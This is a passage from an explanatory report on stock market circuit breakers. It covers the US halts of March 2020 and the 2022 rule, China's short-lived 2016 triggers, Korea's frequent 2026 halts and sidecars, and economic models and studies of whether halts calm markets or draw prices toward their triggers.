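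The SEC agreed that the halts had worked mechanically and caused no apparent harm, but it found the evidence on volatility inconclusive. Three halts came so soon after the opening that the group could not compare quote volatility before and after them. Volatility in US stocks is usually highest at the opening and lower later in the morning, so it would probably have declined on those days even without a halt. Volatility also appeared to rise in smaller stocks and some funds after the morning halts, and in some securities after the one on 18 March, but this didn't show that the halts caused the increase.

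The SEC acknowledged that the effects of halts are difficult to separate from everything else, because halts are rare and happen when volatility is already high. That seems right. On 16 March, the market traded for only a second before the halt, far too little for a useful comparison. The 18 March halt allows a better before-and-after comparison, but one halt on a day of changing news can't show what effect halts have.

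The evidence that the halts did no harm is stronger, though it is mostly about whether markets kept functioning. The group examined auctions, quotes and pauses, but did not estimate any harm to investors who urgently needed to sell or hedge and had to wait at least 15 minutes.

### Halts in the first few minutes

The designers of the original rule wanted to give investors time to learn about a sudden fall and respond, but in March 2020 the news had often been public for hours before the morning halts. According to AP's *Stock trading temporarily halted on Wall Street after market plunge* (2020), Trump announced the travel ban in a televised address on the evening before the second halt. He first suggested that it would also apply to trade and cargo, then corrected himself on Twitter. Investors had good reason to be confused, but they had all night to work out what he meant before trading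 opened.

The task force considered several ways to avoid a halt near the opening. The exchanges could have started monitoring the index at 9:45 a.m. or set a higher trigger for the first 15 minutes. They could also have treated a steep fall in futures before the opening as sufficient warning, and halted trading only once the index had fallen 13 percent. After 9 March, several members doubted that such early halts made sense, but they changed their minds as more occurred and firms became used to them.

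The task force decided against an exemption, and the MWCB Working Group agreed a year later. The first 15 minutes are often the most volatile of the day, and technical faults may also appear then. Bad news could arrive at 9:29, leaving investors almost no time to assess it. An exemption would also complicate the rule and require firms to prepare for an untested procedure.

The possibility of news at 9:29 is a good reason to keep the protection, because a halt then would do what the designers intended. Familiarity is a weaker reason, since people can get used to a rule that isn't very useful. The task force had also decided not to recommend changes unless it found a specific fault. This sensibly guarded against unintended effects, but it required critics to show that early halts did harm without requiring supporters to show that they helped.

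### Why the triggers stayed the same

In 2016, a subcommittee advising the SEC suggested raising Level 1 to 10 percent, partly because selling in China had reportedly intensified as prices approached a 7 percent trigger. The MWCB Working Group saw no such effect in March 2020, though other researchers dispute that conclusion. The one person who served on both bodies agreed that a higher trigger was no longer needed.

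The group also noted that the S&P 500 had fallen at least 7 percent below its previous close on only 16 days since 1962, including the four in March 2020. This suggests that Level 1 halts will be rare, but it doesn't show that 7 percent is a better threshold than 8 or 10. Level 1 had also been triggered only four times, all within ten days during the same crisis. The group also kept the halts at 15 minutes, partly because CME had just changed when futures reopen and the group didn't want to change two things at once.

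It left open whether a large number of single-stock pauses should trigger a market-wide halt, as SIFMA had proposed in 2012. March 2020 provided almost no evidence on this, because only three S&P 500 stocks had paused before the halt on 9 March, one before the halt on 18 March, and none before the other two. SIFMA's concern that paused stocks would distort the index therefore hardly applied to these halts, although unopened stocks had a similar effect on 16 March.

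### The permanent rule of 2022

The exchanges first tied the market-wide circuit breaker pilot to the limit up-limit down plan. When that plan became permanent in April 2019, they gave the pilot its own expiry date of 18 October 2019. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021), they later extended the pilot twice, by a year each time. The final extension ran to 18 March 2022.

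The NYSE applied to make the rule permanent in July 2021. The SEC began formal proceedings in September, concerned that the exchange had not committed to taking part in the tests it required of trading firms and had not provided for continuing checks on whether the design still suited the market. The NYSE addressed both points in February 2022, and the SEC approved the amended rule on 16 March, two days before the pilot expired. The proposal received no comments, compared with ten letters on the 2012 redesign.

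The approval left the triggers, halt lengths and choice of index unchanged but added several duties. The NYSE must take part in every industry-wide test of the halts. Firms it designates for systems testing must join at least one test a year, then confirm that they could receive the halt and reopening messages and send orders afterwards. A firm that could not process a message must tell the exchange which one and, if it knows, why.

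After any market-wide halt, the exchanges and FINRA must analyse how it worked and send the SEC a report with recommendations within six months. They must also review the rule if the market falls more than 5 percent, or if an exchange changes how it reopens stocks after a halt. In those two cases, they need to send the SEC a report only if they recommend a change.

The quarterly reviews proposed in 1988 did not keep the triggers up to date. The new duty to report after a halt has a clear deadline, but the duty to review near misses is weaker. If the exchanges review a 6 percent fall and find no problem, they don't have to send the SEC a report explaining why.

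### Near approaches since 2020

The S&P 500 came within about one percentage point of another Level 1 halt on 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. It was down as much as 5.97 percent during the day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Stock tumult dredges up memories of COVID trading halts in U.S* (2025). Fewer than 20 of the index's stocks were up at the time. The fall was large enough to require a review under the 2022 rule.

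US stocks had lost about 10 percent over two days, but the rule measures each day separately. Investors had a night between the two falls to consider the news, so an automatic pause might have added little. A fund that had to cover large losses on both days would still have faced their combined effect.

The next serious test of the circuit breakers came in November 2026, when stocks linked to artificial intelligence fell sharply. On 5 November, the S&P 500 fell 4.36 percent, from 7,688.62 to 7,353.73, its worst day since April 2025, according to finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Just Fell More Than 4% in a Day* (2026). The index closed about 203 points above that day's Level 1 trigger, which Lanz put at 7,150.41 in *S&P 500 Plunges, Wall Street Fears Circuit Breaker*.

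On 20 November, the S&P 500 fell another 3.7 percent, its seventh daily loss in a row, as WLRN's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) reported. That left it more than 10 percent below its record close of 6 October. The Dow, which the circuit breakers used before 2013, fell only 1.9 percent that day, about half as much, because it contains fewer of the technology companies that were losing value. Nvidia lost 13.8 percent. The choice of index can therefore matter a great deal when losses are concentrated in a few very large companies.

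None of this appears to have caused a market-wide halt. Closing losses of 3.7 and 4.4 percent don't rule out a deeper fall earlier in the day, but a halt would have been the first in more than six years and would almost certainly have dominated the news. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* opened its account of 5 November with the size of the fall and the losses in AI stocks, not a halt. On 25 November, stocks recovered most of their steep early losses by the close, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

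On 23 November, after Nvidia had reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, futures on the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, rose to their 7 percent upper limit about ten minutes before the stock market opened. CoinGape's *Nasdaq Halts Futures Trading After 7% Surge, Stocks Surge at Market Open* (2026) called this a trading halt, although the limit only prevented trades at higher prices. The stock market opened normally, and the S&P 500 gained 5.34 percent that day.

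The index closed at 7,401.26 on 2 December, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026). A 7 percent fall from that close would take it to about 6,883.

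## Tiered halts in China in 2016 and Korea in 2026

Under the current US rule, the first level has halted trading on only four days, and the market has never gone on to reach the second. China and Korea provide more examples of both situations. In January 2016, China's two triggers were two percentage points apart, and prices fell from the first to the second within minutes on two days of the same week. Korea's main stock index fell to its first trigger 11 times between March and November 2026 but never reached the second.

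### Four trading days in China

In the summer of 2015, the CSI 300, an index that covers about 70 percent of the Chinese stock market by value, lost 45 percent in three months. The China Securities Regulatory Commission collected public comments on a market-wide circuit breaker for two weeks that September. It announced the final rule on 4 December, to take effect on 1 January 2016.

A 5 percent move in the CSI 300 from its previous close stopped trading in stocks and index futures for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move stopped it for the rest of the day, according to Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. Unlike the US halts, the Chinese halts applied to rises as well as falls.

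The first trading day under the rule was Monday 4 January. The resumption times in the table are based on the assumption that each halt lasted exactly 15 minutes.

| | Monday 4 January | Thursday 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, halt begins | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
| Trading between the two steps | Under 7 minutes | About 1 minute |

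Chinese stocks normally traded for four hours a day, but on 7 January they traded for about 13 minutes. Traders had seen on the Monday how little time there might be between the two steps, so anyone who still wanted to sell at 9:57 had good reason to do it at once. This may be why prices crossed the gap even faster than they had on the Monday.

The market lost more than 10 percent of its value over the four days. Regulators suspended the rule from 8 January in order to "smooth" trading operations, an explanation that left unclear what they thought had gone wrong. Many commentators said the circuit breakers had made the panic worse.

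### What the studies of those days found

Jian and colleagues looked for a magnet effect in the prices of Chinese index futures. They used second-by-second records from 18 December 2015 to 7 January 2016, grouped into one-minute intervals. For each minute under the new rule, they measured how far the CSI 300 was from the 5 percent trigger. They then tested whether futures prices were more likely to fall further, more volatile, or more likely to jump when the index was closer to the trigger. They defined a jump as a move too abrupt to fit the volatility of the previous hour.

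Further falls did not become more likely near the trigger, and volatility stayed about the same. But jumps became significantly more likely, especially downward ones. Trading volume also rose, while the supply of waiting orders at the best prices barely changed. Jian and colleagues take this as support for a magnet effect, in which more people hurry to trade as the trigger nears, and which average price changes alone would not have shown.

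A falling market might produce jumps without any circuit breaker, so the study repeated the test on a period before the rule, when the index had also moved far enough to trigger a halt had the rule existed. In that period, the distance from the hypothetical trigger had no significant effect on jumps. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the rule itself changed how people traded.

The study had very little data. It found ten jumps in the 624 trading minutes under the rule (1.6 percent of minutes), compared with 13 in the 2,700 minutes just before the rule took effect (0.5 percent). The index fell to the trigger only twice, and the data for 7 January cover only the 12 minutes before that day's first halt. Jian and colleagues say that no major economic news arrived during the four days, but acknowledge that nobody can observe what would have happened without circuit breakers.

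They also left out everything after the first halt on each day, because the halt could have biased the results. Their findings therefore cover the pull of the 5 percent trigger, but not the few minutes of trading between 5 and 7 percent, when the close spacing of the two triggers should have mattered most.

Individual Chinese stocks also had daily price limits, usually 10 percent in either direction. Traders could therefore lose the chance to trade because of a market-wide halt or a limit on a particular stock. Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, used high-frequency returns for the index and individual stocks and found that the two restrictions reinforced each other.

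The study's most surprising result comes from a few stocks that rose to their upper limits while the rest of the market collapsed. On one measure, the pull of the upper limit increased six-fold when the index came within 3 percent of a circuit breaker trigger. Some buyers were apparently hurrying too, which fits the idea that people feared being unable to trade at all. The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction, given the small number of stocks and the choice of measure.

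*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared A shares, which trade in yuan, with B shares, which trade in foreign currencies. It concluded that the halts had delayed price discovery, the process by which trading adjusts prices to news, and had contributed to volatility and speculation. This is plausible, because people who couldn't finish selling on Monday afternoon still had shares to sell on Tuesday.

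All three studies report signs of a magnet effect and conclude that the circuit breakers did not calm the market. But they cover the same two days, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than similar results from three separate crashes.

### How the Korean halts work

The Korea Exchange runs two stock markets with separate halts. In the larger market, whose benchmark is the KOSPI (Korea Composite Stock Price Index), trading in all stocks stops for 20 minutes if the index falls at least 8 percent below its previous close and stays there for one minute. The next two triggers are declines of 15 and 20 percent, also held for one minute, according to the Korean news report *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째* (뉴스토마토, 2026). The 20 percent trigger closes the market for the day. The 15 percent trigger causes a temporary halt like the first, according to *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI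 fell more than 8%* (UA.News, 2026), which relays an account in The Rio Times.

The one-minute condition keeps a brief dip or a faulty price from stopping the market, but it also lets prices fall further before the halt. On 6 November 2026, the KOSPI was down 8.52 percent when trading stopped. In the US, a single index value at or below the trigger is enough to halt trading.

During Korea's 20-minute halt, the exchange refuses new orders but lets people cancel old ones. It then collects orders for ten minutes and matches them at a single price, so ordinary trading stops for 30 minutes in total. US exchanges collect orders for the reopening during the halt itself. In Korea, the list of waiting orders can only shrink until the auction period begins. This may be a concern because US investors cancelled more orders than they placed during the first halt of 1997. But everyone in Korea has time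 to think during the halt and then a fixed period to send orders.

The exchange also has a milder measure called a sidecar. If futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of large companies, fall 5 percent for one minute, the exchange suspends program selling (computer-driven sell orders for baskets of stocks) for five minutes. A 5 percent rise suspends program buying in the same way. Ordinary orders continue to trade. The New York Stock Exchange had a similar five-minute delay for computer-driven orders in the 1990s.

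### Eleven halts in eight months

The first two KOSPI halts of 2026 came on 4 and 9 March, during the war between the United States and Iran. The table lists the other nine. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) and Malay Mail give approximate times for the halts on 26 June and 13 July, and 서울신문 (2026), a Seoul newspaper, gives one for 7 July.

| Date | Halt began | Fall at that point | Background |
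|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | 9:03 a.m. | 8.40% | Chip stocks fall worldwide |
| 23 June | 2:33 p.m. | 8.07% | The index had closed at its high for the year the day before |
| 26 June | about 12:10 p.m. | Over 8% | Investors take profits in large technology stocks |
| 7 July | about 1:51 p.m. | Over 8% | Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix fall by up to 10% |
| 13 July | about 1:28 p.m. | Over 8% | The US and Iran exchange new strikes |
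| 28 July | 10:13 a.m. | 8.02% | A Chinese memory-chip maker lists its shares, raising fears of competition |
| 29 July | 12:31 p.m. | Over 8% | Investors doubt that spending on AI will pay off |
| 15 October | 12:38 p.m. | 8.00% | High US inflation and more doubts about AI |
| 6 November | 9:03 a.m. | 8.52% | Technology stocks fall in New York after the US midterm elections |

The halt on 6 November was the 11th of the year and the 17th ever, according to 세계일보's *코스피, 8%대 급락에 서킷브레이커…20분간 매매중단후 재개*, a Yonhap news agency report. Yonhap's English service called it the tenth of the year in The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The English service seems to have missed one of the two halts in late July. It called the 29 July halt the eighth in The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), although Korean reports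 had already counted the 28 July halt as the eighth.

On the day of the July strikes, the Free Press Journal (2026) counted 13 halts since 2000, including seven in 2026. Korea therefore had six halts in the 26 years before 2026, and it had 11 in the following eight months. The 2026 total was still 11 on 23 November, according to Head Topics' *코스피 사이드카 102회 발동, 30년 만에 기록적 변동성 장세*, an aggregator's summary that gives the wrong year for these events but the same count as Yonhap.

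None of the 11 halts led to a second-level halt, at 15 percent. A second-level halt would have counted as another halt on the same day as the first, but all 11 fell on different days.

Korea's 8 percent trigger is higher than the US Level 1 trigger of 7 percent, so Korea probably had so many halts because its prices moved much more. One reason for the larger moves is that two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, make up a large part of the index. On 15 October, they were down about 10 and 11 percent. The Free Press Journal also links leveraged funds to the swings in SK Hynix. A fund that promises twice a stock's daily return has to sell after a fall to keep that ratio, much as portfolio insurers sold in 1987.

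### How prices moved around the Korean halts

On several of these days, the sidecar took effect hours before the full halt. On 23 June, it suspended program selling at 11:40 a.m., and the halt followed at 2:33 p.m., according to 세계일보's *8%대 급락에 코스피 서킷브레이커…사이드카도 잇단 발동*. On 7 July, the gap was almost three and a half hours. The five-minute suspensions didn't prevent the later halts, but they didn't set off a rapid fall towards the halt threshold either.

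Most sell-side sidecars were not followed by a halt. By 8 June, the exchange had used them 11 times in the KOSPI market that year, according to SBS's *급락에 코스피 서킷 브레이커 이어 사이드카도 발동*, compared with three halts. On 23 November, a sidecar stopped program selling at 11:33 a.m. with the index down about 5 percent. The index fell as much as 5.8 percent but was down only 3.2 percent shortly before the close, International Business Times' *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026) reported. If nearby triggers always drew prices towards them, more of these days should have ended in a halt. There could still be a weaker pull, or one that starts only when the decline is close to 8 percent.

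The sidecar, the milder measure, can also come too late. On 8 June, the full halt began less than four minutes after the market opened, and the sidecar followed at 9:34, after trading had resumed, with KOSPI 200 futures down 6.26 percent. As in the US in March 2020, people had to wait for the opening to trade on overnight news, and the halt then stopped them almost immediately.

Prices moved in different directions after the halts. On 23 June, the index fell further, ending the day down about 10 percent, then climbed back above 9,000 over the next two days. On 26 June, it recovered part of its loss and closed down between 5 and 6 percent, according to 김 (2026), in *하루 만에 상승폭 다시 반납한 코스피… 올해만 5번째 서킷브레이커*. Any relief after the 28 July halt lasted at most a day, as the index's decline passed 8 percent again on the 29th.

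On 15 October, the index closed down 7.57 percent, slightly above the level at which trading had stopped. Figures in The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026) imply that it closed at almost the same level on 20 October, after gaining about 4 percent and losing it again. The next morning it rose by more than 4 percent. There was no sign of the collapse that followed the first halts in China, though these moves don't show that the halt calmed investors.

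The halts that day were also not coordinated across markets. KOSDAQ, the exchange's second market, which lists many smaller technology companies, reached its own 8 percent trigger at 12:23 p.m. The main market kept trading until it halted 15 minutes later, according to 이 (2026) in *코스피·코스닥 동반 ‘서킷’… 하이닉스 -11%·삼성전기 -16% 폭락*. Selling may have moved from one market to the other, as the designers of the US halts had feared, though the same news was pushing down chip stocks in both.

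### Frequent halts and the pressure for change

In 2026, Korea came close to having the routine halts that Robert Kirby had wanted in 1988. Frequent halts give traders practice, but traders may stop treating them as warnings. In Korea, this complaint has been mainly about the sidecar, which is triggered far more often than the full halt.

By early August, the exchange had used the sidecar a record 74 times in its two markets that year, according to the opinion column *매일매일 발동되는 사이드카, 폐지 논의할 때 됐다* (박, 2026). 박 called for a full review of whether to keep the sidecar, arguing that it distorts prices and no longer suits a market with so much automated trading. In September, 이 (2026) warned in *잦아진 사이드카, '비상벨'의 신뢰를 되살릴 때다* that investors would come to treat an alarm that sounds every other day as background noise. Later that month, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reported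 growing doubts about whether the sidecar still worked.

Despite the doubts, the exchange's market-wide halt on 6 November used the same 8 percent trigger and 20-minute pause as in June. Ministers and regulators turned to other measures at an emergency meeting on 22 November. 오마이뉴스's *정부 대책에도 '속수무책' 코스피... 장중 4600대로 추락* lists preparations for a fund to buy stocks, looser limits on share buybacks, and closer checks for illegal short selling. Unlike a halt, which only gives buyers time to appear, the fund could buy stocks itself, but the government had not yet decided when to use it or how much to spend.

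On the morning of 23 November, after eight halts, the KOSPI was about 48 percent below its closing high of 22 June. The rule is meant for disorder within a single day, so this isn't a fair test of it, but it does show that halts don't protect people from a long decline.

### Spacing, severity and ordinary volatility

The table compares the three rules. Distances are in percentage points of the previous close.

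| | United States | China, January 2016 | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 7%, 15-minute halt | 5%, 15-minute halt | 8%, 20-minute halt and 10-minute auction |
| Second step | 13%, 15-minute halt | 7%, market closes | 15%, temporary halt |
| Third step | 20%, market closes | None | 20%, market closes |
| From first step to second | 6 points | 2 points | 7 points |
| From first step to closure | 13 points | 2 points | 12 points |
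| Days the first step was reached | 4, in March 2020 | 2 of 4 trading days | 11 in 2026 |
| Days the second step was reached | None | 2 | None in 2026 |

The Chinese triggers were only two percentage points apart, or about two days' average movement even in a calm market. In late December 2015, one-minute returns on CSI 300 futures had a standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, of 0.077 percent. If each minute's move were independent of the last, the standard deviation over a 270-minute trading day would be 0.077 × √270, or about 1.3 percent. If daily moves also followed a bell-shaped distribution, the average move, up or down, would be about 1 percent, excluding overnight changes.

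In the first three weeks of February 2020, the S&P 500's closing level changed by an average of about 0.6 percent a day, so the six-point gap between the first two US halts was about ten times the average daily move. Markets are more volatile when they are about to halt. Under the Chinese rule, the one-minute standard deviation rose to 0.181 percent. Over the 240-minute trading day then in force, that implies an average daily move of about 2.2 percent, which is more than the gap between the first halt and the one that closed the market for the day.

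Korean stocks were exceptionally volatile in 2026. Up to 8 June, KOSPI 200 futures moved the 5 percent needed to trigger a sidecar on about one trading day in five. The S&P 500's closing loss of 4.36 percent on 5 November 2026 would not have reached that threshold. Percentage triggers adjust to an index's level but not to its volatility. In Korea, 8 percent falls had been years apart, but in 2026 they could happen on two consecutive days.

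Korean prices swung violently without reaching the second trigger, so high volatility alone doesn't explain the difference between Korea and China. The wider spacing of Korea's triggers is one likely reason. On 23 June, the KOSPI fell about two percentage points past its first trigger. With the Chinese spacing, this would have closed the market or come very close to doing so. Instead, trading resumed with the next halt almost seven percentage points away.

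The severity of the second step is just as good an explanation. After the first halt in China, people who kept their shares risked being unable to sell until the next day. In Korea, they risked another temporary halt at 15 percent, and trading ended for the day only at 20. A rush to sell may depend on how much further the market can fall before it closes for the day, and little on the number of steps in between.

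These cases can't separate the effect of closely spaced triggers from that of an early closure, because China combined the two, as the US did on 27 October 1997. None of these markets has tried two closely spaced triggers that both lead to short halts. Korea and the US have widely spaced triggers and a temporary second halt, but neither has reached that halt under its current rule, so nobody knows how people would trade as the market approached it.

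Several other differences support the same conclusion. The Chinese rule was brand new, the market had crashed a few months earlier, and individual investors accounted for much of the trading. Individual trading doesn't seem to be enough of an explanation by itself, because Korea also has more than 14 million small investors, and on 15 October they were net buyers while foreigners sold. The price limits on single stocks may have mattered more. The usual limit in China was 10 percent, so many stocks must have been near their own floors when the index was down 7 percent, which gave their owners a second reason to sell quickly. Korean stocks had more room to fall, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics was down almost 17 percent at one point on 15 October.

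Chinese regulators suspended both steps together, so no one could tell from later trading which one had been at fault. They could have learned more by changing one feature at a time, for example by replacing the closure at 7 percent with another 15-minute halt, but it is understandable that they didn't want to experiment after the first week.

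## Whether halts calm a market or speed its fall

Economists have argued about circuit breakers since the United States adopted them. Supporters expect a halt to bring back buyers who left because trading had become too unpredictable. Critics expect traders to sell sooner to avoid being trapped by the halt, which would bring the market to the trigger faster. Both could be right about the same day, with selling speeding up before the halt and buyers returning after it. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, found that academic results on circuit breakers were mixed and leaned slightly against them, while exchanges and regulators viewed them favourably.

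### How a halt could bring buyers back

When prices move fast, investors don't know what price they will get. Suppose a fund thinks a stock is worth $50 and sees it quoted at $46. By the time its market order executes, it might pay $44 or $54. A limit order at $46 would stop it from overpaying, but that order is most likely to trade when bad news has just made the stock worth less. So the fund may buy very little, or wait.

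*Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) presents two models in which neither market orders nor limit orders let traders account for everything they would need to know for the market to settle where supply matches demand. The resulting error is small on an ordinary day. An unusually large wave of orders makes it large, and the market can crash because of the way people have to trade. Sifat and Mohamad add that, in this account, well-informed traders withdraw if they think uninformed selling is behind the fast price moves, and that these traders also don't know how many other buyers are still watching.

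A halt replaces continuous trading with an auction at a single price. Traders have to wait, but they learn more about the price. If the fund can see that the stock will probably reopen at around $47, it can expect to gain about $3 a share with much less risk, so it will probably buy more. Greenwald and Stein claimed only that properly designed circuit breakers may help, and much depends on what people can see during the halt.

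Connault (2020), writing for the exchange IEX, examined orders placed during the halt of 9 March 2020. New orders on Nasdaq peaked ten minutes into the halt, when Nasdaq sent its first message about order imbalances. This fits the idea that buyers were waiting for information, although programs that respond automatically to such messages may have placed some of the orders. Just before the auction in QQQ, a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, the highest bid was $205 and the lowest offer was $187. About 25,000 shares on each side could trade at around $193. When opinions differ that much, a single price for everyone seems fairer than a rapid series of trades at very different prices.

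However, the consolidated data stream carried almost no live updates during the halt. Traders could get them only from the exchanges' own data feeds. Investors without those feeds knew less about the current price than they had while the market was open, whereas Greenwald and Stein's argument requires a halt to leave them knowing more.

Some older evidence supports halts. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) examined a small stock market in October 1987 that used halts and disclosed order imbalances for an hour before its auction. The halts reduced the initial price loss and the imbalance of orders at the next day's opening, but did not affect how far prices eventually moved. That is roughly what one would hope for, because a halt that helps buyers find the right price shouldn't change that price.

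*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) suggests, based on a computer simulation, another way halts could help. In the simulation, mistaken orders and stop-loss orders (automatic orders to sell once the price falls to a set level) arrive for a limited period. That period continues during a halt, so fewer of these orders reach the market and prices swing less. This is realistic for a faulty program that somebody can switch off during the halt. But a fund that has to sell to repay a loan still has to sell 15 minutes later, so the simulation probably overstates how useful halts would be in a crash caused by real losses.

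Greenwald and Stein's argument also assumes that buyers have withdrawn. This clearly happened in October 1987. But before the first halt of 1997 and the halt of 18 March 2020, the supply of orders near the market price was close to normal by the available measures, so there were fewer missing buyers for the halts to bring back.

### Why sellers might hurry

A fund that must sell 10,000 shares by the end of the day might plan to sell half at 1 p.m. and half at 3 p.m., so that new buyers have time to appear in between. If the market is down 6 percent at 1 p.m., the fund's managers might sell all 10,000 shares at once because a halt could prevent the later sale. This would push the price down further than the original plan would have. If enough funds did the same, they could set off a halt that would not otherwise have happened.

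Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, turned this idea into a formal model. In the model, the rule leads traders to trade earlier than they would otherwise choose to, which can make prices more variable and exaggerate their movements. Each fund in the example is acting sensibly given the rule, so better information or calmer traders wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

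Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that covers both a main market and a smaller, less liquid one. He found that before a halt, traders move from the main market to the smaller one, taking liquidity with them. Prices then vary less on the main market and more on the smaller one. The designers of the 1988 rule had hoped that stopping all markets together would keep selling from moving elsewhere. In Subrahmanyam's model, this can work during a halt but not in the hours before it.

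The rush to sell is like a bank run, in which depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, argue that runs can also happen in stock markets and send prices into a downward spiral. They describe circuit breakers as the standard tool for containing such runs. But an exchange with a circuit breaker publishes every morning the level at which it will halt trading, whereas a bank doesn't usually announce the level of withdrawals at which it will close.

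The fund in the example could wait out a 15-minute halt at 1:30 p.m. and still sell at 3 p.m. It would have a much stronger reason to sell early if the halt closed the market until the next day, as the second halt did in China.

### A model of investors who disagree

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) combines a detailed model of the magnet effect with a test on US data. An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) explains how the model works. The model leaves out panic, jammed order systems and hidden information to show how a circuit breaker affects a market that was working well.

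The model has one stock, which pays out at the end of the day, and two groups of investors who disagree about how much it will pay. Each group knows what the other thinks but doesn't learn from it. The optimists take on leverage by borrowing from the pessimists to buy extra stock.

The optimists can manage their leverage while the market is open by selling some stock whenever the price falls. Someone with $100 who borrows another $50 can hold $150 of stock. If the market closes and the stock then loses two-thirds of its value, the remaining $50 is all owed to the lender. In the model, once the circuit breaker is triggered, the market stays closed for the rest of the day, and investors won't accept any chance of losing everything. The optimists therefore have to repay all their loans by the time the market closes.

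The optimists can pay back their loans only by selling stock to the pessimists. The price has to fall until the pessimists are willing to put all their wealth into the stock. When trading halts, the price therefore equals the pessimists' valuation, however little of the market's wealth they own. In an open market, the price would be an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by wealth.

The figures in this example are invented, and investors would normally disagree much less over a single day. The optimists value the stock at $102 and the pessimists at $96. The optimists own 90 percent of the wealth, so the stock would trade at about $101 in an open market. The exchange closes the market if the price falls to $93. Bad news then lowers both valuations by about 3 percent, to $99 and $93.

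| | Optimists own 90% of wealth | Each group owns half |
|---|---|---|
| Price after the news, with no circuit breaker | about $98 | about $96 |
| Price after the news, with closure at $93 | $93, and the market closes | $93, and the market closes |
| Extra fall caused by the rule | about $5 | about $3 |

In both columns, the market closes after news that would have left the price well above $93 without the rule. The extra fall is larger when the pessimists own less, because the open-market price is then further from their valuation. Chen, Petukhov and Wang call this result surprising, since one might expect a small group of pessimists to have little influence.

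The price drops below its open-market level well before the halt, because the optimists can see the trigger approaching and reduce their leverage in advance. Each piece of bad news also moves the price more than it would in an open market, which makes prices more volatile near the trigger. The effect is stronger early in the day, presumably because a halt would then keep the market closed for longer.

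The 2017 draft defines the magnet effect as the difference between the probability of reaching the trigger within a given time with the rule and the probability without it. The difference is negligible far from the trigger and generally grows as the price falls. Very close to the trigger it shrinks back to zero, because the price is then almost certain to reach it either way.

Anyone who chooses a trigger using price records from before the rule existed will underestimate how often it will halt trading. The SEC relied on a count from such records in 2012 when it concluded that Level 1 halts would remain rare. The four halts since then all came in one crisis, so they can't show whether the SEC was right.

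In the model, a circuit breaker's effect on volatility depends on how volatility is measured. A tighter trigger reduces the typical gap between a day's highest and lowest prices and makes very large gaps less likely, because trading stops before prices can fall further. But prices move more sharply within that narrower range. A price that goes from $100 to $95, back to $100 and down to $95 again has a range of $5, although it has moved $15 in total. Investors who have to pay their lenders as prices fall may benefit from the smaller range, while those who trade throughout the day would notice the sharper movements.

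Chen and colleagues found that a circuit breaker can raise or lower investors' overall welfare, depending on which of two motives for trading matters more. One is sharing risk, as when a person who can't afford a large loss sells to someone who can. The other is speculation on mistaken beliefs, and people who trade this way may be better off if a rule limits how much they can bet. The 2017 draft was less favourable to circuit breakers, concluding that the rule reduced welfare by limiting risk sharing. The newer conclusion makes the model less useful for deciding whether to have circuit breakers at all, since nobody knows how much trading on a given day is irrational speculation.

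The basic model is closer to the US Level 3 than to Level 1, because its market doesn't reopen until the end of the day. An investor with leverage faces much less risk in a 15-minute halt, so Level 1 should pull prices toward it less strongly unless people expect one halt to lead to another. The model also has no panic or missing information, so its halt can't provide the benefits Greenwald and Stein hoped for. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted this pattern in the theoretical work generally, with models that follow prices close to a trigger tending to show a magnet effect, and models in which some traders know more than others giving results more favorable to circuit breakers.

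### The test on US futures

In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school, Vereckey describes how Chen and colleagues tested the model on individual trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures from 2013, when the current rule took effect, to 2020. They calculated the market's distance from its nearest trigger and examined how trading changed as that distance shrank.

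Volatility rose at an increasing rate as the market approached the trigger. Sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises, and trading volume was unusually high. These results match the model. The test draws on more than the four days when trading halted, so it has far more data than most studies of the subject.

However, the market nears the trigger only after a steep fall, and volatility and volume usually rise in steep falls with or without a circuit breaker. The 3:25 p.m. cut-off, after which only Level 3 applies, could help separate the two explanations. An index that is down 6 percent is one percentage point from a halt at 3:20 but 14 points from one at 3:30. If traders were hurrying because of Level 1, the pressure should ease after 3:25. But the index is rarely down that far so late in the day.

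### Conflicting studies of March 2020

The most favourable academic-style study of the March 2020 halts is *Circuit breakers and market quality*, by research staff at the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry group. The federation announced the paper in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. The study used detailed trade and quote records from the four halt days, covering stocks at the bottom of the S&P 500 and others just outside it.

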